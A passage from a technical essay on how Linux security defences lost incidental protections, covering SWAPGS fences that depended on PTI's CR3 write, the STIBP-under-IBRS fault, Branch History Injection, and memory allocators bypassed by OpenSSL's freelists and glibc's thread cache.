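With PTI on, the user path already includes a write to CR3. This write is serialising, which means the processor finishes all earlier instructions before starting later ones. *Prepare entry code for Spectre v1 swapgs mitigations* (Josh Poimboeuf, 2019) therefore leaves the fence out of the user path when PTI is on, to "avoid unnecessary lfences". Intel suggested the same omission "for optimal performance". The kernel path has no such write, so it needs its own fence with or without PTI.

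Gleixner later summarised the arrangement in a few lines of simplified code:

```
if (from_user) {
    swapgs();
    lfence_if_not_pti();
    pti_switch_cr3();
} else {
    lfence();
}
```

On some paths the CR3 write comes before SWAPGS instead. He explained that this makes no difference, since a processor that has wrongly entered the first branch can't get past the write in either case. But the write has to be inside the branch, because if it came before the check, the processor could complete it and then mispredict the branch.

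PTI's designers needed the register write only to change the memory map. The write also happened to prevent an extra swap, and in this case the developers knew about that protection and relied on it.

The rules for turning the fences on arrived with Linus Torvalds's merge of the branch *x86/grand-schemozzle* (2019), named after the code word that developers had used for the flaw while it was secret. With the defence at its default setting, they worked like this:

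| SMAP blocks the attack | Processor runs ahead past SWAPGS | PTI | Fence on user path | Fence on kernel path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | On or off | No | No |
| No | No | On or off | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | On | No, the CR3 write replaces it | Yes |
| No | Yes | Off | Yes | Yes |

SMAP, the feature that stops the kernel from accessing a program's memory by accident, helped because programs could then put only addresses from their own memory into GS. On processors vulnerable to Meltdown, SMAP doesn't stop speculative access to program data in the cache, so Linux doesn't rely on it there. The developers also noted in the code that a planned feature, FSGSBASE, would let programs put kernel addresses into GS, and that SMAP would then offer no protection.

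The second row includes AMD processors without SMAP. AMD's manual had described SWAPGS as serialising, which would have made it a barrier. The developers noted that this was technically wrong, but that according to AMD, later reads through GS wait until the new value is in place. That was enough for this purpose, though it shows the risk of relying on a side effect because a manual describes it.

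An older Intel machine with PTI on belongs in the third row. Booting it with PTI off moves it to the fourth, and Linux automatically inserts the missing fence. The machine loses its protection against Meltdown but keeps its protection against SWAPGS. (The setting `mitigations=off` disables both.) In the notation used earlier, the coverage of the SWAPGS defence, C(t | X), stays the same when PTI is removed from X, because the developers had written a replacement for the one part of PTI that the defence used.

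### The write that looked unnecessary

That replacement depends on whether PTI is on, which Linux checks once at startup. Linux does not check whether each path still contains its CR3 write.

One path handles an unusual error that occurs when the kernel is loading a new GS value for a program. The load can fail while the program's value is in the register, so the handler has to swap GS even though the error comes from the kernel. Until 2020 the handler executed SWAPGS, then the optional fence, then the switch to the kernel's page tables.

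In April 2020 Lai Jiangshan, an engineer at Alibaba, proposed deleting the CR3 switch. *Remove unneeded kernel CR3 switching* (2020) gives only one reason, which is that the kernel's page tables must already be in use when this load fails, so switching to them is unnecessary. He was right about the page tables. Gleixner committed the final version, which removed a single line, on 11 June.

That line was the path's only barrier when PTI was on. Without it, the processor could speculatively execute with the program's value in GS. Machines with PTI off still had their fence, so the change exposed only those with PTI on, which was the default on Intel processors vulnerable to Meltdown. The load may rarely fail, but an attack only needs the processor to wrongly predict that it has.

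Speed doesn't seem to have been the motive, since Lai didn't mention performance. He sent the patch in a series of three called "x86: cleanups", and the other two removed a superfluous operator and an unused label.

Lai had also followed Chesterton's rule. He knew why the write was there and showed that this reason no longer applied. The other reason was hard to see from the code. The line directly above the write, `FENCE_SWAPGS_USER_ENTRY`, produced no instruction with PTI on, but a reader would naturally take it to be the barrier.

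### The fence lost in a reordering

A different entry routine, `paranoid_entry`, handles events that can arrive at almost any moment, even halfway through another entry to the kernel. It can't assume that the kernel's page tables and GS value are already in place when an event interrupts the kernel, so it checks each separately. Because the routine writes to CR3 only if the page tables need changing, Poimboeuf had given it an unconditional fence, placed after the two branches of the GS check rejoin so that it protected both.

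*Switch CR3 before SWAPGS in paranoid entry* (Chang Bae, 2020) moved the page-table switch to the front of the routine. FSGSBASE required this because the kernel would have to fetch its GS value from an internal table that is reachable only through its own page tables. The new routine returned at once if GS already held the kernel's value, and otherwise went on to the swap and the fence. Although the commit message reads "No functional change", the patch left the early-return branch without a fence, so a missed swap was possible there whether PTI was on or off.

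That may have been true when Bae wrote the patch. An earlier version dates from May 2019 and entered a development branch that June, before the SWAPGS fences became public. When the developers returned to it in 2020, they had to fit the old reordering around the new fence. Lai later suggested a further reason in *Fix swapgs fence* (2021): a single fence serving both branches had hidden the fact that each needed one.

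This lapse is a weaker example of the problem than the deleted CR3 write. The developers dropped half of an intended protection while making room for a new feature, which is a more ordinary mistake than removing a side effect that another defence relied on.

### Discovery and repair

In September 2021 Lai noticed the missing fence in `paranoid_entry` while working on a series of 41 patches that rewrote much of the entry code from assembly language into C, and he sent a correction. Neither gap was found through a test or an attack.

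The correction was partly wrong. Lai had correctly put a fence on the early return, but had changed the one after the swap to the kind that the kernel omits when PTI is on. Gleixner pointed out that this routine can't rely on a CR3 write even with PTI on. Lai replied that he "didn't notice" the fence's dependence on PTI, and realised that his deletion the previous year had left another path without a barrier. Gleixner, who had committed that deletion, replied that he "did not spot that either."

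Getting the repairs into the kernel took more than two months. In November the kernel developer Borislav Petkov pointed out that a correct version of the `paranoid_entry` repair contained the same fence twice. Lai's next version put the fence in the wrong place, and Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, noticed that the processor could still run ahead with the old GS value. Lai explained that he had misremembered Gleixner's remark about the order of the steps and applied it to the fence, when Gleixner had meant the CR3 write. Zijlstra also found the names of the two fences "utterly confusing". This is understandable, because the "user entry" fence guards against a wrong guess on arrival from the kernel, and the "kernel entry" fence guards against one on arrival from a program.

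Petkov committed *Add a fence for kernel entry SWAPGS in paranoid_entry()* (2021) on 3 December. *Use the correct fence macro after swapgs in kernel CR3* (2021), the repair for the deleted write, followed directly. By then, both gaps had existed in the development code for almost eighteen months. The maintainers sent the repair for `paranoid_entry` to the 5.10 series on 6 December, so at least that gap had also reached released versions of Linux.

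### How much harm was possible

The practical danger was probably small. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-1125* states that the company knew of no way to exploit the original flaw on Linux, even before any fences were added. SUSE, another Linux distributor, also knew of no exploits and considered the risk low because an attacker would probably need to combine the flaw with others. Bitdefender, which had the most reason to stress the danger, wrote in *What it is, and how to not let Spectre wreak havoc again* that the only systems known to be vulnerable ran Windows on modern Intel processors. These assessments concern the original flaw, and the two gaps reopened only parts of it. The messages published with the repairs mention no attack.

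The performance saving that created the dependency may also have been small. Red Hat found that the SWAPGS fix had no measurable effect in its benchmarks. This is imperfect evidence of the saving, because the fix already left out the user-path fence on machines with PTI on. Still, when the developers repaired the error path, they gave it a fence that is present with or without PTI, which removed the dependency there.

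So concern for speed played a part in 2019, when the developers left out a fence because PTI made it redundant, but not in 2020, when a code cleanup and a new feature opened the gaps. By then the omission was part of the code, and a developer who wasn't thinking about speed could turn it into a vulnerability.

### Where the dependency was written down

Poimboeuf explained the dependency in his commit message, and a comment in the file that chooses the defences at startup records that PTI can replace the fence because its CR3 write is serialising. A developer changing how PTI is switched on or off would probably read that file, but Lai was editing a different one, and the write he deleted had no comment. A comment in a third file described what the fences prevent but didn't mention that one of them is empty when PTI is on.

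After discovering his mistake, Lai proposed adding a comment to inform developers that the user-path fence needs a serialising operation such as the CR3 write. He also proposed combining the swap and the CR3 write into a single command, so that nobody could delete one without the other. Gleixner rejected the combined command without giving a reason.

A comment would very likely have helped with the deleted write. But comments may not be enough in general, because `paranoid_entry` had one right beside its fence. That comment explained why PTI couldn't replace the fence, but not that both branches needed the fence. Bae's patch moved the comment into the one branch that still had a fence.

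Ordinary tests couldn't have revealed either gap. To find them, someone would have had to follow every path from the check to the first use of GS, both with PTI on and with it off, and look for a barrier each time.

Developers still try to remove CR3 writes, now openly for speed. Lai's *Avoid redundant CR3 write on paranoid returns* (2023) skips one on the way out of the kernel when the page tables don't need changing, and the version that the maintainers accepted describes writing CR3 as "expensive on some machines". This change doesn't reopen the old gap, because the SWAPGS fences protect the way in. But it is justified by the same kind of argument as in 2020, that the right page tables are already in force, and we can't tell from that whether anything else relied on the write.

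## Branch-prediction defences narrowed for speed

The SWAPGS attack depends on the processor wrongly guessing which of two branches a program will take. Processors also guess where a jump will lead when its target isn't fixed in the code, and an attacker can influence those guesses. Linux has several defences against this, which differ in coverage and speed. In 2022 its developers left one out because another provided the same protection as a side effect. But to save time, they were already switching the second defence off whenever ordinary programs ran, which was when that side effect was needed.

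### How Spectre variant 2 works

An indirect branch is a jump whose target the program computes as it runs, such as when the kernel looks up which function should handle a request. The processor predicts the target from past targets stored in its branch target buffer. The Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* explains that affected processors don't fully distinguish between branches at different addresses. An attacker's program can therefore train the buffer with its own jump, and the processor may use the resulting prediction for a jump in the kernel or another program. The victim then speculatively runs a piece of its own code chosen by the attacker (a "gadget"), which leaves traces of secret data in the cache. This attack is called Spectre variant 2, or branch target injection.

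In this way a program can attack the kernel or whatever runs next on the same core, and a virtual machine can attack its host. With hyperthreading, a core's two threads may also share the branch target buffer, so a program on one thread can attack a program running at the same time on the other. The 2022 fault concerned attacks from a sibling thread.

### The defences and their costs

Retpoline, short for "return trampoline", is a software defence in which the compiler replaces each indirect branch in the kernel with a sequence built around a return instruction. It uses a return because processors normally predict returns from a separate list of recent calls, the return stack buffer. If the processor starts executing instructions before it knows the real target, it stays in a harmless loop until the target is known. Developers can compile other programs the same way, but the kernel's retpolines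 don't protect those programs.

IBRS (indirect branch restricted speculation) is a control that Intel added to existing processors through microcode updates. Linux sets the IBRS bit to 1 on every entry to the kernel and back to 0 on every exit. Leaving it at 1 would not fully protect some processors, which need the kernel to write the bit again after each entry. Poimboeuf recalled that the developers had also found it "very slow" when they tried leaving the bit at 1 while programs run, years earlier.

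STIBP (single thread indirect branch predictors) stops one thread from controlling the indirect-branch predictions of its sibling thread. The developer Andrew Cooper calls it "horribly expensive under the hood" on older Intel processors. Intel's *Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors* advises switching it off before a thread goes to sleep, because leaving it on can affect the other thread's predictions. AMD declined to recommend it as a "performant mitigation" for Windows and Linux. Linux therefore made it optional. LWN describes one setting that turns it on only for programs that request it through the `prctl` system call, and another that also turns it on for programs that use seccomp.

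Newer Intel processors have Enhanced IBRS, which has to be switched on only once, at startup. According to the kernel documentation, it is more efficient than retpoline. Because the IBRS bit stays set while programs run, it also protects those programs from sibling threads. AMD introduced a similar feature, Automatic IBRS, with its Zen 4 processors, but it protects only the kernel, not programs.

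| Defence | Protects the kernel from programs | Protects a program from the sibling thread | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retpoline in the kernel | mostly | no | slower than enhanced IBRS |
| IBRS in the kernel only | yes | no | slows the kernel |
| IBRS left on everywhere | yes | yes | very slow |
| STIBP | no | yes | very slow on older Intel chips |
| Enhanced IBRS (Intel) | mostly | yes | faster than retpoline |
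| Automatic IBRS (AMD) | yes | no | usually faster than retpoline |

### Retbleed and the return of IBRS

Retpoline works only if the processor predicts returns from the return stack buffer. When that buffer is empty, Skylake-era Intel processors fall back on the branch target buffer, which an attacker can train. According to the kernel documentation, retpoline covers "most, but not all, cases" on these machines. In 2022 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich exploited this fallback in a practical attack, Retbleed, and showed that an attacker could also control return predictions on some older AMD processors.

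Linux went back to IBRS on Intel processors vulnerable to Retbleed. Gupta (2022), in *x86/speculation*, added it as an option and made the kernel choose it automatically on those processors unless the user had turned the Retbleed defence off. The developers accepted a slower safeguard because the one it replaced covered too little. The patch, dated 14 June 2022, also introduced the fault later recorded as CVE-2023-1998.

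### A condition that was too broad

Before this patch, the code that chooses protections for programs skipped STIBP in three situations: when the processor lacked it, when hyperthreading was impossible, and when enhanced IBRS was on. Gupta's patch widened the third condition to include plain IBRS. Intel's guidance seems to support this, since it says that STIBP is unnecessary "when IBRS is enabled". But Linux enables plain IBRS only in the kernel. On an affected machine, the sequence was as follows:

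1. A program asked the kernel for protection against Spectre variant 2.
2. The kernel was using IBRS, so it treated STIBP as unnecessary and left it off.
3. When control returned to the program, the kernel cleared the IBRS bit to save time.
4. The program ran without protection from the sibling thread.

Borislav Petkov, the maintainer who had committed the patch, said that switching IBRS on at kernel entry and off at exit was "always the intent", so the decision to skip STIBP was unsound from the start rather than undermined by a later optimisation. In the notation used earlier, the developers skipped STIBP because C(IBRS | on everywhere) includes attacks from a sibling thread, but their kernel provided only C(IBRS | on in the kernel only), which does not include them.

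The program's request still turned on a barrier called IBPB, which clears the branch predictions when the core switches from one program to another. Only the protection against a program running at the same time was missing.

Gupta's patch also removed STIBP from the kernel's status report when plain IBRS was in use. The report normally shows whether STIBP is disabled, forced or conditional, so an administrator checking for the warning "STIBP: disabled" would not have found it. The report also omits STIBP with enhanced IBRS, where the omission is harmless.

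### Finding the fault

José Oliveira and Rodrigo Branco reported the problem. Singh (2023) posted a first correction in *x86/speculation* on 20 February, and told the maintainers about a proof of concept on a Skylake machine, in which one thread trained the other's branch predictions despite the defences.

The demonstration required a victim program that avoided calling the kernel, because each call sets the IBRS bit, which clears the attacker's training of the branch predictor and so shortens the time available for the attack. Programs that frequently call the kernel therefore kept some accidental protection, and someone testing with such a program could easily have missed the fault.

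The maintainers had trouble understanding the report. Hansen wrote that he was "quite confused about what exactly the problem is". Petkov first replied that programs could request STIBP because the option was in the code. Singh pointed out that the kernel ignored the request when IBRS was on. Petkov then found a note by Poimboeuf in the 2022 commit message, "no STIBP with IBRS", and asked whether this had been an omission or a deliberate choice. Poimboeuf answered that the note should have said eIBRS (enhanced IBRS). The error was also in the code, which matched the note as written.

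Cooper objected to a comment in Singh's draft that repeated the phrase "not needed". He wrote that setting the IBRS bit implies STIBP, "which reads differently". His wording makes clear that STIBP can be implied only while the bit is set. He suggested choosing STIBP separately from IBRS, according to whether the user wants it for programs. Petkov thought this would be cleaner but would need more work on the code, so he preferred to start with the smaller fix.

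### How many machines were exposed

NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes the fault on virtual machines at "at least one major cloud provider" and on physical machines whose users forced IBRS at startup. That probably understates the exposure, since Gupta's patch selected IBRS automatically on Retbleed-affected Intel machines. Phoronix's *Linux Inadvertently Has Been Leaving IBRS-Mitigated Systems Without STIBP* describes the fix as applying to Skylake-era systems generally. The fault affected only machines using hyperthreading. Programs that hadn't requested STIBP lost protection only if an administrator had tried to turn it on for every program, because the kernel ignored that setting too.

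The patch was queued for Linux 5.19, and maintainers also copied it to older stable versions still in use. The 5.15 series received it in July 2022 and the 5.4 series in October.

OSV's *CVE-2023-1998* (2023) rates the vulnerability's severity as medium, at 5.6 out of 10. The attack is complex and requires running code on the same machine, but it could seriously compromise confidential data. The entry misleadingly lists affected kernel versions back to 2.6.12. Because it gives the commit that introduced the fault as unknown, the database counts every version before the repair, including many years of kernels that predate Gupta's patch.

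### The repair and its documentation

Petkov committed Singh's fix on 27 February 2023, and it became part of Linux 6.3. Singh restored the old condition, so that only enhanced IBRS makes the kernel skip STIBP. He also added a comment explaining that plain IBRS loses its cross-thread protection when the kernel clears the bit. A second patch added the explanation to the documentation, which Petkov had requested "because we will be wondering next time again".

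Many users waited much longer for the repair. Cascella (2023) opened Red Hat's record of the problem, *CVE-2023-1998 kernel*, in April. Red Hat released its repair for Enterprise Linux 9 on 1 August, and for the main version 8 in November. Users with extended support for version 8.8 got it in June 2024, more than fifteen months after Singh's repair entered the kernel's development code.

The kernel cleared the IBRS bit for speed, and STIBP was optional for the same reason. But speed doesn't explain why the kernel refused STIBP to programs that requested it, since requesting it meant accepting the slowdown.

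### The same mistake on AMD processors

The new documentation stated that enhanced IBRS "enables STIBP too". This is true of Intel's version, but Linux used the same internal label for AMD's Automatic IBRS. Phillips, adding support for AMD's feature in *x86/cpu*, explained that the two share a label because they are switched on in similar ways. Linux made Automatic IBRS the default on processors that have it because it is typically faster than retpoline. The repaired condition therefore still skipped STIBP on these AMD machines, where nothing else protected programs from sibling threads.

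Phillips corrected this in July 2023, five months after Singh's repair. The first version of the original AMD patches had kept STIBP on at all times, but this part "got dropped by mistake" from the second version onwards. When asked, Phillips knew of no way that STIBP would slow these processors down apart from the loss of shared predictions. The developers chose Automatic IBRS for speed, but there is no sign that they left out STIBP for that reason.

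Cooper had nearly identified the problem in the February discussion. He listed Intel's original IBRS, AMD's ordinary IBRS and AMD's Automatic IBRS as three mechanisms with different effects on programs. He also warned that STIBP works differently on AMD, where turning it on doesn't remove predictions that the threads already share, so the kernel has to issue an IBPB barrier afterwards.

In both the Intel and the AMD case, retpoline had never protected programs from sibling threads, but programs could request STIBP while the kernel used retpoline. When the kernel changed its own defence, it also removed that option. Comparing retpoline with its replacement would not have revealed the loss, because finding it required checking which other protections the kernel offered in each mode.

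### Branch History Injection

On newer Intel processors, the kernel has used enhanced IBRS instead of retpoline by default. This looked like a good exchange. Enhanced IBRS is faster and also covers firmware and attacks between threads, which the kernel's retpolines don't. (Gupta's patch shows the developers handling the firmware difference carefully: if the kernel uses retpoline, it turns plain IBRS on around calls into firmware.)

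*Branch History Injection* (Barberis et al., USENIX Security 2022) showed that programs could still manipulate the kernel's branch predictions despite enhanced IBRS. Processors record recent jumps in a branch history buffer and use this record to choose which stored target to predict. According to Intel, enhanced IBRS separates the kernel's stored targets from those of programs, but on many processors the kernel and programs share the branch history. A program can't insert its own target into the kernel's predictions, but it can arrange the history so that the processor picks the wrong target from those the kernel has used.

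Retpoline blocks Branch History Injection in the kernel, and the kernel documentation lists it as a protection. The attack relies on the processor mispredicting an indirect branch, and retpoline removes those branches. Enhanced IBRS leaves them in place and protects only one of the inputs to the prediction. Both defences act on the first of Behrens's four steps, where the attacker steers the processor, but retpoline blocks more ways of doing so.

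Retpoline works only if the processor doesn't use the branch target buffer to predict returns, and Retbleed exploited processors that do. Some newer Intel processors have a restricted form of this fallback, so retpoline is reliable on them only if the kernel can switch the fallback off. Retpoline also doesn't protect firmware or programs compiled without it. It does stop Branch History Injection in the kernel on suitable processors, while enhanced IBRS stops attacks that retpoline doesn't. Linux can run both together, but this loses some of the speed gained by replacing retpoline with enhanced IBRS.

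Whether retpoline's extra protection was incidental depends on how broadly D(s) is defined. Retpoline's designers wanted to stop attackers from steering the kernel's indirect branches, which includes Branch History Injection, but nobody had that method in mind. A review in 2021 that compared the two defences against known attacks would probably have favoured enhanced IBRS, and testing each defence with those attacks would also have left out Branch History Injection. Checking which inputs to the kernel's predictions a program could still influence would have been more promising, since the shared history buffer is one of them.

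### Findings since 2024

For a while, the only known practical way to use Branch History Injection was through eBPF, a feature that lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel. If ordinary users couldn't use eBPF, an attacker would have to find suitable code already in the kernel, which nobody had shown was possible. Researchers then did so with an analysis tool called InSpectre Gadget, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure. GitHub's *GHSA-J32H-9RM6-P2C5* (2024) states that the attack could leak arbitrary Linux kernel memory on Intel systems despite all deployed defences, and rates its severity as moderate.

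The kernel documentation now recommends either BHI_DIS_S, a processor control that restricts the use of branch history, or a software sequence that clears the history. Phoronix found that this fix slowed some workloads on a recent laptop chip. Repairing the defence that replaced retpoline has therefore used up some of the time saved by the switch.

Other researchers found ways around the isolation that enhanced IBRS was meant to provide in 2025. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi's attack, Branch Privilege Injection, exploits the fact that Intel processors can record a prediction slightly late. If control passes to the kernel before a program's prediction is recorded, the processor may label it as the kernel's. In *Training Solo*, Wiebing and Giuffrida used the kernel's own code to train the processor to mispredict the kernel's branches. Separating programs' predictions from the kernel's can't stop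 this, because no prediction has to cross between them.

AMD's IBPB barrier, which Linux offers as an alternative defence against Retbleed, has also needed strengthening. The barrier alone doesn't protect against an untrusted sibling thread, so in August 2022 *x86/bugs* (Phillips, 2022) made the kernel turn on STIBP alongside it. Two years later, developers fixed another gap. *Linux Fixes Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier "IBPB" Handling For Older AMD CPUs* (Larabel) reports that on older AMD processors the barrier left the return stack buffer uncleared, so some data could still leak. Petkov expected little practical effect because the barrier isn't the default defence.

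### A protection that depends on going idle

The Linux kernel documentation's *Cross-Thread Return Address Predictions* describes a clearer case of incidental protection. On some AMD processors, when one thread goes idle, its sibling can use the idle thread's return predictions. Linux already fills the return stack buffer with safe targets when it switches to the idle task, as part of its defence against Spectre variant 2. This also happens to protect the kernel from the cross-thread problem.

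KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, can let a virtual machine go idle without handing control back to the host. This avoids a switch but also skips filling the buffer, even though that defence is still switched on. The sibling thread could then use a return target that the virtual machine controls.

Linux now handles some of the known dependencies between these defences explicitly. Its newer code first chooses each defence and then revises some choices in light of the others, which matters more now that administrators can also select defences by type of threat. According to comments in the code, the Retbleed defence is chosen after the one for Spectre variant 2 because it depends on whether the kernel is using IBRS, and STIBP is chosen later still because some Retbleed defences require it. The new code should make it harder to lose STIBP by changing another setting, but it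 wouldn't have prevented the AMD mistake, in which developers gave two processor features the same label although only one of them protected programs.

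## Memory allocators that skip the system's checks

KVM's shortcut for idle virtual machines bypasses a defence that is still switched on. Programmers have also bypassed the checks that catch memory errors in ordinary programs. The encryption library OpenSSL recycled its own memory because some systems were slow to do so, and this bypassed the operating system's protections. In 2017, the developers of the GNU C library (glibc), which most Linux programs use, added a faster way to handle memory requests that lacked several of the library's own checks.

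### What an allocator does and what it can check

When a program needs memory, for example to hold an incoming message, it requests a block from the memory allocator, which is usually part of the system's standard library. In C, the program calls `malloc` to get a block and `free` to release it. The allocator keeps freed blocks for later requests, normally without erasing their contents.

C doesn't stop a program from misusing a block. The program can read or write past the end, keep using the block after freeing it, or free it twice, after which two parts of the program may receive the same block. Attackers exploit all of these errors. A hardened allocator can't correct them, but it can often make them harmless or crash the program before an attacker benefits:

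- Guard pages are ranges of addresses with no memory behind them. If a block sits directly in front of one, a read past the block's end crashes the program. A message on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2014) notes that OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, aligns some blocks to the end of a page by default.
- Overwriting replaces the contents of freed memory with a junk value. The manual text quoted in FreeBSD's *OpenSSL CVE-2014-0160 (openssl) in 10-STABLE workaround?* (2014) describes this as a debugging option that slows programs down and is normally off.
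- Consistency checks look for signs that the program has freed a block twice or damaged the allocator's own records.

These checks target kinds of error rather than particular bugs, so they protect every program that uses the allocator, even against undiscovered bugs. However, Novark and Berger analysed the allocators of Windows, Linux, FreeBSD and OpenBSD and found that attackers could still exploit them.

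The allocator's designers intend this protection, but a program's developers get it without doing anything, as Firefox's did when the browser used seccomp. They can lose it without noticing if their program stops calling `malloc`.

### OpenSSL's own list of buffers

OpenSSL encrypts connections for many web and mail servers, and each connection needs buffers for incoming and outgoing data. OpenSSL kept used buffers on two lists of its own, one for reading and one for writing. Leaf SR (2014), a security blog, explains that OpenSSL put each buffer it had finished with at the front of the list if the size matched and the list held fewer than 32 buffers. The next request for that size took the buffer at the front. OpenSSL called `malloc` only when the list had nothing suitable, so a buffer could serve many connections without going back to the allocator.

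OpenSSL's developers used their own memory allocation routines for speed. Unangst, in *analysis of openssl freelist reuse*, writes that `malloc` had been slow "long ago and far away". Kriegisch (2014), in *heartbleed*, summarises an email by Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, as saying that the developers used these routines on every system to avoid the slower but safer allocators that some systems had.

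The lists drew wide attention in April 2014, when researchers disclosed a bug in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. One side of a connection can send a short "heartbeat" message, which the other side sends back to show that it is still there. OpenSSL didn't check that the length given in the message was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive a reply that included whatever followed the message in the server's memory.

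De Raadt blamed OpenSSL's developers for bypassing OpenBSD's protections. "OpenSSL is not developed by a responsible team," he wrote (quoted in Clubley, 2014). According to Dark Reading's *Did A Faulty Memory Feature Lead To Heartbleed?*, he also said that Heartbleed "would not have worked at all" if the allocator had wiped the memory. OpenBSD's developers started their own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL. In their slides about it, they call the replacement for `malloc`, not Heartbleed, "the final straw".

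### What happened without the list

Ted Unangst, an OpenBSD developer, looked for a way to reduce the damage from Heartbleed. OpenBSD's allocator has an option to overwrite old memory, which would have filled the attacker's reply with a meaningless repeated byte. But in *heartbleed vs malloc.conf*, Unangst explains that the option had no effect on buffers in OpenSSL's lists, so he rebuilt OpenSSL with a setting that leaves them out. The web server nginx then refused connections at random when using the rebuilt library.

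Within about two days he had found the cause, which was an old bug in OpenSSL:

1. OpenSSL reads incoming data into a buffer and processes part of it.
2. If the program has turned on a memory-saving option, as nginx does, OpenSSL releases the buffer even though it still holds unread data.
3. OpenSSL then requests a buffer so that it can continue reading.
4. With the list, it usually gets the same buffer back with the data intact. Without the list, it gets a different buffer, can't find the data and drops the connection.

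The list therefore hid the bug most of the time but didn't make it harmless. Another thread could take the buffer between steps 2 and 3, and data from one user's connection could then end up in another's. Red Hat's analysis also distinguishes single-threaded programs, where OpenSSL gets the same buffer back, from multithreaded ones. The bug is listed as CVE-2010-5298, and Unangst found that someone had reported it four years earlier.

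He argued that the developers would easily have discovered the bug if they had ever tested OpenSSL with a normal `malloc`. According to OpenBSD's slides, neither its own allocator nor the bug-finding tools Valgrind and Coverity detected the memory errors hidden by OpenSSL's replacement layer. That layer therefore removed both users' protection against attacks and a way for developers to find their own mistakes. The hidden bug also made the lists harder to remove, because programs like nginx had come to depend on them.

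### What a hardened allocator would have changed

Ben Laurie, one of OpenSSL's developers, told Dark Reading that the lists should be off by default, but that they had "made no difference whatsoever" to Heartbleed. Leaf SR also concluded that the lists did not make OpenSSL more vulnerable. Reinhold (2014), in *Heartbleed and malloc*, reported that the heartbeat code didn't seem to use them. Salz (2014) replied in the same discussion that only ordinary application traffic used them.

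The code that Leaf SR prints supports Reinhold about the reply, because the heartbeat function requests the reply's memory in the ordinary way. But the leaked data came from the memory after the incoming message, and OpenSSL reads incoming data into buffers that can come from the list.

Dukhovni (2014) gives the example of the mail server Postfix, which always wipes the memory it frees. An attacker could still use Heartbleed to retrieve fragments of emails from it, because OpenSSL's pool held the unencrypted text of earlier packets. This is hard to reconcile with Laurie's view that, for the most part, the pool could leak only encrypted data.

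De Raadt's claim can hold only where the allocator wiped memory, and even there it covers only freed memory. Most allocators didn't wipe memory by default, as Andrews (2014) pointed out on the NANOG list, so using `malloc` directly wouldn't have protected OpenSSL on an ordinary server.

RSA, a common encryption method, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, so anyone who learns one prime can work out a server's private key. The Light Blue Touchpaper post *Heartbleed and RSA private keys* describes how a security researcher collected 10,000 Heartbleed replies from a test server running nginx and found 242 fragments of a prime that were long enough to reconstruct it. OpenSSL had left them in freed memory when it moved a number to a larger buffer without wiping the old one, so an allocator that wiped freed blocks would have removed them. Other researchers recovered complete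 primes, but according to the post's later correction, these came from a copy that OpenSSL kept in use for its calculations, so no allocator could have wiped it.

The following table combines these accounts:

| Data in the server's memory | Wiping on, OpenSSL's lists in use | Wiping on, lists removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old traffic in released connection buffers | can leak | wiped |
| Fragments of the key in freed memory | wiped | wiped |
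| The copy of the key in use | can leak | can leak |

Guard pages might have protected the last row by stopping the read before it reached memory in use. Unangst expected them to crash the server but couldn't trigger a crash. He suspected that OpenSSL's buffers were large enough to contain the whole read, but he didn't establish their size. If he was right, an attacker on OpenBSD would have seen only old data.

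De Raadt therefore overstated what the allocator could have done. Wiping would have greatly reduced the harm by preventing the leak of many old emails, web forms and key fragments, but it wouldn't have removed the bug or reliably protected the key. Laurie was closer to the truth for servers that didn't wipe memory, because the protection that the lists bypassed wasn't turned on there.

### The thread cache in the GNU C library

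OpenSSL bypassed the allocator from outside. In glibc, the bypass was part of the allocator itself.

glibc's allocator has to stop a program's threads from changing the same records at the same time. It used to do this with locks, which take time even when no other thread is waiting. Version 2.26, released in August 2017, introduced a cache for each thread (the "tcache"). When a thread frees a small block, the block goes into its cache, and the thread's next request for that size can reuse it without a lock. *The GNU C Library version 2.26 is now available* (Poyarekar, 2017) lists this first among the new features and reports significant gains in a wide variety of workloads.

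glibc's *malloc per-thread cache* (2017) tested the cache on nine sets of memory requests, some recorded from real applications and some artificial. The cache cut total time to 83% of its previous value on average (range 69% to 91%) and raised memory use by about 1%. The tests replayed only the memory requests, so a complete program would gain less. glibc's developers (2017) still found the gain attractive enough to make the cache a condition for releasing version 2.26.

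In February 2018 Moritz Eckert, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked on glibc's mailing list whether people were aware of the cache's security implications. Ondřej Bílka called the question pointless, since the checks were there "just to help developers fix their errors, nothing more". The glibc developer Carlos O'Donell argued that the checks act only after an attack has happened. Eckert disagreed. A bug may let an attacker overwrite only a few bytes, and the attacker often needs the allocator's own operations to turn this into control of the program. The checks are meant to stop the attack at that point.

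They disagreed about D(s). If the checks were only a debugging aid, their protection against attackers was incidental, and the cache's designers had no particular reason to preserve it. In Eckert's view, the protection was intended and the designers had dropped it. *Automatic Techniques to Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives* (2020), which presents a tool for finding attacks on allocators, supports Eckert's view. It calls the evaluation of the cache's security improper and says that the missing checks made exploitation easier.

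### The checks that came back

The older code could detect simple cases of a program freeing the same block twice, but this test did not cover blocks that went into the cache. In November 2018 Delorie, the engineer who had contributed the cache, wrote a new test for it, which he called the fix for "a regression". The new test entered the development code after version 2.28.

The new test adds little work. When a block enters the cache, the allocator writes a marker into an unused part of it, and removes the marker when the block leaves. If a program frees a block that already contains the marker, the allocator searches the cache to rule out a coincidence before stopping the program. Delorie (2018), in *tcache double free check*, acknowledges that the test misses double frees in which a different thread frees the block the second time, because one thread can't access another's cache. However,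 the test immediately exposed a double free in a run of glibc's own test suite, and the same patch corrected the library code responsible.

The repair also had a bug. The new test could read beyond the end of the cache's table and crash the program (Weimer 2018, *malloc*). Florian Weimer, another glibc developer, withdrew the repair from the stable 2.28 series within days and fixed the bug in the development code the same month.

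A second missing check concerned very large requests. The allocator adds space for its own records to every request, and if the requested size is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to a small one. According to Tenable's *CVE-2017-17426*, the cache in version 2.26 introduced a path that did not check for this wraparound. The program could then receive a block much smaller than it requested and write past the end of it.

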